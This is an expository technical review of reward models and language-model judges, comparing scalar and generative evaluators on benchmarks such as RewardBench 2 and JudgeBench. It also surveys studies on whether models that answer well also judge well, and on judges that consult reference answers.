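# Using language models' ability to generate text to improve how they evaluate

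## Reward models, language model judges and what generation was expected to add

An evaluator is a model that assesses responses to a prompt. The responses usually come from a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. The evaluator is nearly always a language model too. Some evaluators output a number for each response, while others write text that ends in a verdict, such as a grade or "A is better". Developers need evaluators when no simple rule separates good responses from bad ones. For example, a program can check whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests, but not whether a summary keeps the important points.

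The simplest use of an evaluator is to choose among answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This improves the answers without changing the model that writes them, but it requires extra computation for every prompt. Developers also use evaluators to grade finished models, for instance by counting how often an evaluator rates one chatbot's answers above another's.

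Training depends more on the evaluator than either of these does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model, called the policy, to earn high scores from an evaluator that stands in for human judges. In the loop that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the evaluator scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also penalizes the policy for drifting from a frozen copy made before training.

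One popular algorithm for this step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the evaluator gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how far the response stands above or below its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose one response out of four earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. The update makes the good response more likely and the rest less likely. Because advantages depend only on differences within the group, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if the evaluator gives all four responses the same grade, even if that grade is fair.

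### Scalar reward models

For most of the history of RLHF, the evaluator has been a scalar reward model. To build one, developers take a language model and replace the layer that outputs text with a small layer that outputs a single score. The model processes the prompt and the response, and the new layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the end of the response.

Nobody supplies those numbers as training data. People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 7.3 and much easier to say which of two answers they prefer, so the data consist of pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The link between pairs and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

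$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula gives 73% for scores of 2 and 1, and also for scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. The training loss for a pair is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scored 2 and 1.31 if it scored 1. Training lowers the average loss over many thousands of pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

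The resulting model takes little compute to run because it reads each response once and writes nothing. However, a developer who wonders why a response scored 1 rather than 2 has no explanation to read.

### Language model judges

A large language model (LLM) judge keeps its text output. It receives instructions, a prompt and one or more responses, and writes text that ends in a verdict. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. They tell the model to judge two assistants impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The model must first give a brief explanation, then output A, B or C, where C means a tie.

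Such warnings do not fully work. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), reports that swapping the order of two responses can reverse a judge's ranking. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree.

Li and colleagues sort judges by how many responses they see at once. A pointwise judge grades one response, a pairwise judge compares two, and a listwise judge compares more than two. A pointwise grade can serve directly as a reward, but judges tend to give the same few grades repeatedly. A pairwise verdict such as "A is better" avoids that problem but isn't a number, so it has to be converted into a reward. *RRC* (2026) describes a common conversion, in which the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict word.

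A generative reward model is an LLM judge whose verdicts select responses or train another model, but usage varies. Lambert uses "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" interchangeably. *RightDiff* (2026) reserves "LLM-as-a-judge" for off-the-shelf models without special training, and "generative reward model" for models that write out a judgement before giving a preference. The difference matters when reading leaderboards, because a prompted general-purpose model and a model trained on thousands of examples of judging can appear in the same column.

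### Why writing should help

Nearly all of a language model's training teaches it to produce text, but turning it into a scalar reward model removes the layer that produces that text. This looks wasteful, and there are several more specific reasons to expect that keeping the layer would improve evaluation.

An evaluator has to work through some responses to judge them, for example to find the faulty step in a ten-step solution. A scalar reward model must do this in a single pass through its layers, while a judge can write out the check and build on its own intermediate results, which is the idea behind the GenRM verifiers. Unlike a scalar reward model, a judge also lets developers spend more computation on a hard verdict, by letting it reason for longer or by taking a majority over several verdicts. The effect can be large. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs from difficult tasks, *Skywork-Reward-V2*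 (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at 74.8% with low effort, 81.9% with medium and 86.2% with high.

A language model judge can also follow a rubric, a list of criteria written in ordinary words, so a developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt. A scalar reward model learns its criteria from thousands of labels, and changing them requires collecting new labels and training the model again.

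The last reason is that a model should be able to draw on the same knowledge when it judges as when it answers, so a model that answers better should also judge better. This seems the weakest of the arguments, because scalar reward models also inherit knowledge from their base models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar reward models on several base models and found that those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is strong in mathematics, judged mathematics better than models ten times larger built on Llama. Much of the knowledge evidently remains after the layer that produces text is removed. The argument therefore holds only if a model that still generates text uses more of its knowledge than a scalar reward model does.

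### Three tests

Whether generation improves evaluation is still an open question. An attempt can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep three tests separate.

Static accuracy is how often an evaluator agrees with the labels of a fixed test set. It is the easiest measure to run, and most published comparisons use it. Researchers can measure it in an afternoon.

A harder test of an evaluator is whether it produces a better policy when it supplies the reward. High accuracy on a fixed test does not guarantee this, because the test contains responses collected beforehand, while a policy in training changes under the evaluator's influence and begins to produce text unlike anything in the test. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that the reward model has to extrapolate as training goes on, scoring text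 further and further from its own training data, and that even small rewordings can change its scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test does not necessarily train the best policy.

A language model judge can also need far more computation than a scalar reward model. For a GRPO group of 16 responses, a scalar reward model makes 16 passes over finished text. A pairwise judge that compares every pair in both orders makes 240 calls, and each call may generate hundreds of words. Any gain in accuracy should be compared with the gain from using the same computation in other ways, such as for a larger scalar model or more labels. Scalar designs have also improved. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the single-number layer with one that models a distribution of scores, and reports results close to, and sometimes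 above, those of much larger judges that reason "at much higher cost".

### What the leaderboards show

Scalar models led early on static accuracy. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first standard test for reward models. Each item had a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and an evaluator was correct if it scored the chosen response higher, so guessing gave 50%. Scalar models took the top places among open models, and ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, came first with 89.0%. Prometheus 2, an open LLM judge several times larger, scored 75.3%.

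That result is now out of date, and the benchmark saturated quickly. By 2025 several models scored around 95%. Liu and colleagues found that a rise from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on other tests. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or very similar training data.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts the evaluator must pick the one right response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The prompts fall into six domains, and the final score is the plain average over them:

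- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether an evaluator notices errors of fact, some of them planted.
- Precise instruction following (160) uses checkable demands such as avoiding the letter "u".
- Math (183) sets one correct solution against three incorrect ones.
- Safety (450) covers when a model should comply and when it should refuse.
- Focus (495) sets an on-topic answer against answers to a slightly different question.
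- Ties (102) has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good evaluator scores every right answer above every wrong one and does not have strong favourites among the right ones.

Models that had led on the old benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on the new one. Malik and colleagues had judges both pick among the four responses and rate each one alone, and kept the better result. Some of the main entries from the mid-2025 table follow.

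| Evaluator | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit 72B | judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | judge | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
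| INF-ORM 70B | scalar | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Skywork's scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, has the highest average score. It beats LMUnit, a judge nine times its size that grades against written criteria, and the general-purpose models from Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the Skywork model by 12 points in mathematics, as expected if written reasoning improves evaluation, but trails it by 18 points on Focus, a domain that calls for little reasoning.

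The models in the table differ in training data as well as architecture, so the table doesn't compare architectures alone. The Skywork model's data are unusual. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and cleaned them in two stages. In the first stage, human annotators labelled a small "gold" set under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims, and they could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. LLM judges labelled a larger "silver" set. For each new pair, the pipeline added similar pairs from the gold set to the judges' prompt as examples, and the judges then voted. The team trained a scalar model on the silver labels, checked it against the gold ones, and used its mistakes to choose which pairs to label next. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

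The second stage used no human labelling. The pipeline kept pairs whose existing label agreed with the current reward model and sent the rest to the LLM judges. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified data, filtered the pairs further. The team trained the final models on the remaining 26 million pairs, using only the Bradley-Terry loss.

So the strongest scalar model in the table owes part of its accuracy to LLM judges, whose verdicts helped determine its training labels. The developers run the judges once, while preparing the data, rather than each time the reward model gives a verdict. But the judges helped little on their own. In an experiment on the first round, filtering the data with LLM judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which is within the range of chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the judges'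 prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the judges alone.

The split between reasoning and everything else appears again on JudgeBench. The 8B Skywork scalar model averages 80.0%, against 86.2% for o3-mini as a judge at high effort. o3-mini scores higher on reasoning (89.8% against 75.5%) and coding (100% against 78.6%), while Skywork scores higher on knowledge (76.6% against 67.5%) and leads by a couple of points in mathematics. Long deliberation seems to help a judge much more when it can work out the answer than when it has to know it already.

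The gap is smaller on more recent leaderboards, but they don't settle which kind of evaluator is better. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 evaluators on long responses, some of them tens of thousands of tokens (word pieces) long. A 3B Skywork scalar model came first with 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 with 74.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models perform better overall, but the lead is only 0.3 points and depends on one category, question answering. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models tested, the 3B and the 8B, score above 85% there, while no other model listed passes 62%. Both do poorly on answers that draw on retrieved documents. On mathematical reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches 90.2% and the best scalar model 78.7%. Mathematical reasoning is also the only category in which a rule could verify the labels.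 In the other four, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better response, so the scores measure agreement with those two models.

In the same study, judges scored much lower when they graded each response separately than when they selected the best one from a set. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%, and GPT-4.1 from 74.6% to 53.1%. Much of the drop comes from ties, since judges often gave the right response and a wrong one the same grade, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. This rule is harsh for a leaderboard, but it matches what happens in GRPO, where identical grades provide no training signal. Smaller models trained specifically as judges had learned to compare two responses, and when they were given four, or only one, many of their outputs contained no valid verdict.

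In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still writes that on such tests generative reward models "tend to be behind existing reward models". That seems too pessimistic for mathematics and code. These tables also don't establish how strong judges can be, because the judges in them date from mid-2025 or earlier. Judges at the time could still improve considerably. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers responses that mix text and images, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the expert consensus on 66 to 75% of pairs, while humans agreed with it on more than 90%.

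### From accuracy to use

How well a leaderboard score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on what the model is used for. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 in two experiments. The first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling. An 8B model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, which included mathematics, coding and factual recall, and each reward model picked one response per prompt. The average result correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87, so static accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among answers.

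RewardBench 2 scores were a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in training. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B policy with 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimization, an older relative of GRPO. The policy started at an average of 54.1 over nine tests. Very weak reward models produced weak policies, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to around 60. Some of the highest scorers did worse than that. These reward models came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on a different range of prompts, and either mismatch sharply lowered the policy's results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model, since the finished reward model may not suit their policy.

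Malik and colleagues trained all 17 of those reward models themselves, and all were scalar. Their experiment shows that a reward model can gain several points of static accuracy without improving the policy trained on it, which is reason to distrust a judge's leaderboard gains until someone has trained a policy on its verdicts. They did not test whether written reasoning makes accuracy gains more or less likely to carry over to training.

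## Studies of whether models that answer well also judge well

One argument for using LLMs as judges was that a model that answers better should also judge better. Developers rely on this assumption whenever they pick a judge from the top of a general leaderboard. Researchers have tested it since 2023, and some found that the two abilities barely correlate, while others found that they correlate almost perfectly. Most of this apparent conflict disappears when studies that compare different models are separated from studies that look at individual questions within one model.

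### The Generative AI Paradox

People usually find it easier to recognise good work than to produce it. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that generative models are different, because their training rewards them for producing expert-like text whether or not they understand it. They stated the hypothesis in terms of two scores on a task $t$, one for generation ($g$) and one for understanding ($u$):

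$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \implies u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

A person who writes answers as good as the model's would show better understanding than the model, by more than some margin $\epsilon$.

West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In the first, a model wrote its own response to a task and also picked the right response to the same task from several candidates. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote better responses than humans but was worse than humans at picking the right one. The result depended heavily on the choice of wrong candidates. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a document every time when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. In the second test, models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in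 which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

The hypothesis compares models with people, so a model could fit it and still be better at picking answers than at writing them. The paradox alone therefore does not show that models make bad judges.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, studied the narrower question of whether a model's judgments match its own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Generator-validator consistency is the share of cases in which a model's verdict on an answer matches what the model was asked to produce. Asking a model only whether its own answer is right would not measure this, since a model that always says "correct"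 would score 100%. They therefore also asked models for deliberately wrong answers, or set the model's answer beside an alternative in random order, so that guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, with 95% on trivia but only 62% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation.

A model that gives a wrong answer and then approves it is consistent but not accurate. A consistent model can also be unlikely to write some of the answers it approves. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a question can have many correct answers, which must share the generator's probability. Its definition of consistency therefore requires only that the generator give some probability to each response the model judges valid and none to the rest.

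*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can grade answers to questions they answer correctly. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 answered 905 trivia questions, then graded their own answers, one another's, and those of a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. They graded without reference answers and gave only a label. On questions they had answered correctly themselves, the judges graded only 80 to 90% of answers correctly, though near-perfect grading would be expected. GPT-4 did not mark 7.7% of its own correct answers as correct, and PaLM 2 accepted 262 of 313 wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly.

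Conversely, GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 correct answers from other models to questions it had answered incorrectly. Oh and colleagues saw this as a sign that a judge's verdicts don't rest on its own knowledge. It could also mean that GPT-4 recognised answers it could not recall, or that it tends to accept any answer it is given. Telling these explanations apart requires accounting for whether the judged answer was right.

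### Judging question by question

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale. Three fairly weak models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, answered 100 questions from each of 21 tasks. Eleven judge models from Google, Meta and Mistral answered the same questions, and in a separate run judged each of the weak models' answers as correct or incorrect. Lin and colleagues had them judge one answer at a time (pointwise judging) because comparing two answers resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and so would mix answering with judging.

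Fourteen of the tasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and three were school mathematics. In the other four, the judge assessed another model's choice of which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

At first sight the two abilities went together. On MMLU-Pro and the mathematics tasks, models that answered more questions correctly were generally also better judges. Every judge also did far better on MMLU-Pro questions that it had solved itself. Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on those and 32.7 on the rest. (F1 combines how many of a judge's "correct" verdicts were right with how many of the correct answers it found.)

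But the questions that a judge can solve tend to be easy, so the weak models usually got them right too, and a judge that leans towards marking answers correct will score well on them. The judges did lean that way. On average across MMLU-Pro, the GSM8K mathematics set and the writing questions from MT-Bench, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. On the writing questions alone, the gap was 23 to 36 points.

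To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts about each question: whether the judge answered it correctly ($G$), whether the judge's verdict was correct ($J$), and whether the answer under judgement was correct ($A$). From the ordinary correlations $r$ between these, they computed a partial correlation, which measures the link between answering and judging with the correctness of the judged answer held fixed:

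$$\text{partial correlation} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA} \times r_{JA}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{GA}^2} \times \sqrt{1 - r_{JA}^2}}$$

Suppose answering and judging correlate at 0.35, and $A$ correlates with answering at 0.4 and with judging at 0.5. The product of the last two correlations, 0.20, is the part of the 0.35 that $A$ accounts for. Subtracting it leaves a numerator of 0.15, which gives a partial correlation of 0.19.

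Of the 88 partial correlations, one for each combination of judge and dataset, 71 were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. The MMLU-Pro correlations, which range from 0.13 to 0.29, deserve the most weight because each is based on 4,200 verdicts, compared with 300 for each correlation on the other datasets. Whether a judge can answer a question therefore only weakly predicts whether it will correctly judge someone else's answer.

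This is surprising, because the prompt had told the judges to solve the question themselves before giving a verdict. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to the judges' sensitivity to the response they are judging. A plausible wrong answer may pull the judge's own working towards it. Their remedy, self-reference, adds the judge's own answer to the judging prompt as a reference, using the answer it gave in its separate run, before it had seen the other response. The partial correlation then rose by an average of 0.35 across the three main datasets. The ranges below cover the eleven judges.

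| Dataset | Partial correlation, standard prompt | With the judge's own answer as reference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 0.06 to 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.69 |
| MT-Bench, writing | 0.12 to 0.46 | 0.42 to 0.93 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.12 to 0.33 | 0.61 to 0.82 |

The correlation can rise without the judging improving, though. A judge that checks whether a response matches its own answer is right whenever its own answer is right. When its own answer is wrong, it rejects correct responses and accepts responses that share its mistake. If there are only two possible answers, such a judge's verdict is correct exactly when its own answer is, so the correlation is 1 by construction. This effect probably explains much of the rise on the chat tasks, where the judge mostly had to say which of two replies was better.

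On MMLU-Pro questions that the judge could solve but the weak model had got wrong, self-reference raised F1 scores from between 0.46 and 0.75 to between 0.78 and 0.97. The judge's verdicts got worse when its own answer was wrong. The method beat the standard prompt on MMLU-Pro only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly, a threshold that Lin and colleagues expect to differ between datasets. The method suits a judge that is strong in the subject, when no better reference answer is available.

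### Ranking models as writers and as judges

In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by how well they write and again by how well they judge, then measured how closely the two rankings match.

GPT-4o, a stronger model, served as the gold evaluator, meaning that its verdicts were treated as correct. To rank the models as writers, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each model's responses with those of an older GPT-4, in both orders, and counted wins. To rank them as judges, the researchers had each model choose, without reasoning first, the better response in pairs that GPT-4o had already compared. They measured each model's agreement with GPT-4o using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

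The two rankings were very similar. Their Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, was 0.84 on AlpacaEval (805 varied instructions), 0.97 on Arena-Hard (500 harder, more technical instructions) and 0.94 on WildBench.

For these figures, Liu, Liu and Cohan dropped from the judging test every pair on which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the order of the responses was swapped. That removed 58.3% of the items on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. With those items kept, the correlations fall to 0.74 and 0.79. Dropping them is reasonable if neither response was better, or if GPT-4o was guessing. But a judge used in practice cannot skip close pairs, and in training the policy's responses to one prompt may often be close in quality. The lower figures are probably a better guide to such cases.

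The correlation also depends on which model is the gold evaluator. On Arena-Hard, it was still about 0.9 with Llama 3 70B, but much lower with small models such as Llama 3 8B. And since the same gold evaluator determines both rankings, a model with similar preferences ranks higher as a generator, because it writes responses the gold evaluator prefers, and as an evaluator, because it prefers the same responses.

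A comparison with human preferences avoids that last problem. Liu, Liu and Cohan turned their finding into a benchmark, AlignEval, which measures a model's alignment with human preferences without evaluating anything the model writes. The model judges 2,671 fixed pairs from Arena-Hard, and its score is its agreement with labels from GPT-4o or, in a second version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the labels exist, testing another model requires no calls to an outside judge. The researchers compared AlignEval's rankings of 23 models with those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' replies.

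AlignEval's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.86 using GPT-4o's labels and 0.89 using Claude's. Arena-Hard in its usual form, where a judge reads each model's responses, reached 0.91. IFEval, in which a program checks whether responses obey simple instructions, reached 0.92. Averaging a model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval gave 0.95, so AlignEval adds a little to IFEval.

The models also ranged very widely, from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and across such a range general strength alone will put both rankings in roughly the same order. Among the eleven models that people ranked highest, AlignEval's correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.4 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.6 with Claude's. With GPT-4o's labels, Mistral Small 24B scored above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, although Chatbot Arena placed Claude 18th and Mistral Small 71st. The benchmark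 is therefore much less informative for choosing a judge from a few strong candidates, as developers usually do.

Liu, Liu and Cohan add that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by training it as a judge, without improving its own answers. The link they found therefore holds for general-purpose models but may not hold after specialised training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to base models. It predicts how good a model can become after further training from how well the base model distinguishes responses that meet a rubric from responses that violate it.

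### How both results can be true

Lin and colleagues found a weak link, while Liu, Liu and Cohan found a strong one, but the two findings are compatible because they describe different things. In the invented example below, four models each answer 100 questions and then judge another model's answers to the same questions.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Correct verdicts overall | Correct verdicts where its own answer was right | Correct verdicts where its own answer was wrong |
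|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| B | 60 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| C | 40 of 100 | 67 of 100 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| D | 20 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

The models rank in the same order as answerers and as judges, so the rank correlation is 1. Within each row, though, a model is only five percentage points more likely to judge correctly when it has answered correctly, and the correlation between the two is about 0.05. Whatever makes model A stronger than model D makes it better at both answering and judging, including on questions it can't answer itself.

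A model's general ability is therefore a fair guide to how well it will judge when the candidate judges differ widely in ability, but it doesn't assure that a particular verdict is right. A developer who trusts a judge's verdicts on a set of problems because the judge can solve most of them is relying on the link between solving a problem and judging answers to it, which is weaker than the link between general ability and judging well across models.

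### When checking is easier than producing

The link is weak partly because judging an answer is a different task from finding one. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. This gap can be very large when an answer takes a long time to find but little time to check. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number can take enormous computation, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

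Facts have a different kind of gap between answering and judging, because recognising a name is easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, also describe a gap in matters of taste, where readers can recognise great prose that they could never write. Checking has less of an advantage when the judge has to redo the whole problem to check the final answer, or when the wrong answers are close to the right one. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

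To see where the factual gap comes from, Davidson and colleagues trained open models from four families on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. The researchers then replaced some facts with updated versions. The models gave the new answer when asked, but as judges they accepted the old one as well, so a judge with this weakness would pass outdated answers.

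The gap also appears in much larger models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. At these rates, if one of two proposed scores is right, the model would accept only the right one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it would accept both or neither. So GPT-5.4 is a useful judge of facts it cannot reliably recall. The gap closes on well-documented facts because models both produce and verify them well. More reasoning made no meaningful difference to recall or verification, which fits o3-mini's weaker results on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench.

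A judge can be accurate and still do little to improve the answers it filters. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured the benefit directly. In their set-up, one model keeps proposing solutions until a judge accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted solution is correct equals the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The benefit is therefore

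$$\text{Gain} = \text{Precision} - \text{Solver accuracy}$$

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Precision is then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. If the judge instead accepts 60% of wrong solutions, precision falls to 69% and the gain to 9 points. Accepting too many wrong solutions, which Lin and colleagues also found, therefore greatly reduces the gain.

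Lu and colleagues found that better solvers were generally more accurate judges. But compared with weaker solvers, they accepted more wrong solutions from themselves or from models of the same family, and slightly fewer from other families. A strong model is therefore most useful for judging models from other families. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks.

The difficulty of a problem also affects how much a judge's own solving ability matters. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's solving ability. On easy problems, the two had little or no relationship. On hard ones, greater solving ability helped only up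 to a limit. Studies with different mixes of problems can therefore reach different conclusions about the same judges.

Zhou and colleagues also found that judges miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the solution. GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5 7B at judging solutions from strong models, and neither helped much. If this carries over to training, a fixed judge will catch a smaller share of the policy's errors as the policy improves.

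### More recent judges

Studies from 2026 suggest that the link between answering well and judging well within a single model is still modest. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gave models corrupted responses to repair, with and without a user's feedback. A large model then compared two repairs by a smaller model, one made with the feedback and one without. It preferred the repair made with feedback 87.7% of the time when it could have repaired the response without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. If the two groups were equal in size, this would be a correlation of about 0.19, close to what Lin and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro with a different method. The 72.2% is well above chance, so the judge was of some use even on problems it could not solve alone.

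Language models have also remained lenient judges. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared the marks that experts and language models gave to mathematical solutions. The models tended to be generous when a student's solution took a plausible route or reached the right conclusion, while the experts insisted on the steps that the rubric required. On a separate set of 224 solutions written by language models, the judges' typical error (root mean squared error) was about 1.1 marks for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

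In two of the cases that *RealMath-Eval* examines in detail, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a mark. More mathematical ability would not have helped in those cases, because the judge went wrong in deciding how much to deduct for the error.

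## Judges that consult a reference answer

The simplest way to use generation in judging is to give the judge its own answer as a reference, as in Lin and colleagues' self-reference. The idea dates from soon after LLMs were first used as judges.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 gave wrong verdicts on elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. The researchers took ten mathematics questions, each with answers from two weak models, and had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 verdicts. They counted a verdict as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

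- With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20.
- With a prompt to solve the problem first and then grade, it failed 6 times.
- When it solved the problem in a separate run and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed 3 times.

The second prompt already made GPT-4 work out the answer, but the prompt also contained both candidate answers, and GPT-4 often repeated their exact mistakes in its working. Generating the reference answer in a separate run prevents this copying. The drop from 14 to 3 is large even for such a small experiment, though the difference between 6 and 3 could be chance.

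MT-Bench includes GPT-4's answers as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that 15 of these answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

### RevisEval

Even a correct reference can be unhelpful when a prompt has a wide range of good answers, because the judge may mark a response down merely for differing from the reference. In *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 judged endings for short stories, and adding a human-written ending as a reference lowered its rank correlation with human scores from 0.24 to 0.18. In translation, where good versions tend to resemble one another, a human reference raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.41.

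RevisEval creates its reference by revising the response being judged. The model receives the instruction, the response and the criteria, and improves the response, or returns it unchanged if it is good enough. The model then judges the original response using the revision as the reference. To compare two responses, the method picks one at random to revise and shows the model the other as guidance, with a warning that it may not be better. Zhang and colleagues also tried revising each response separately, but each revision biased the judgment towards the response it came from.

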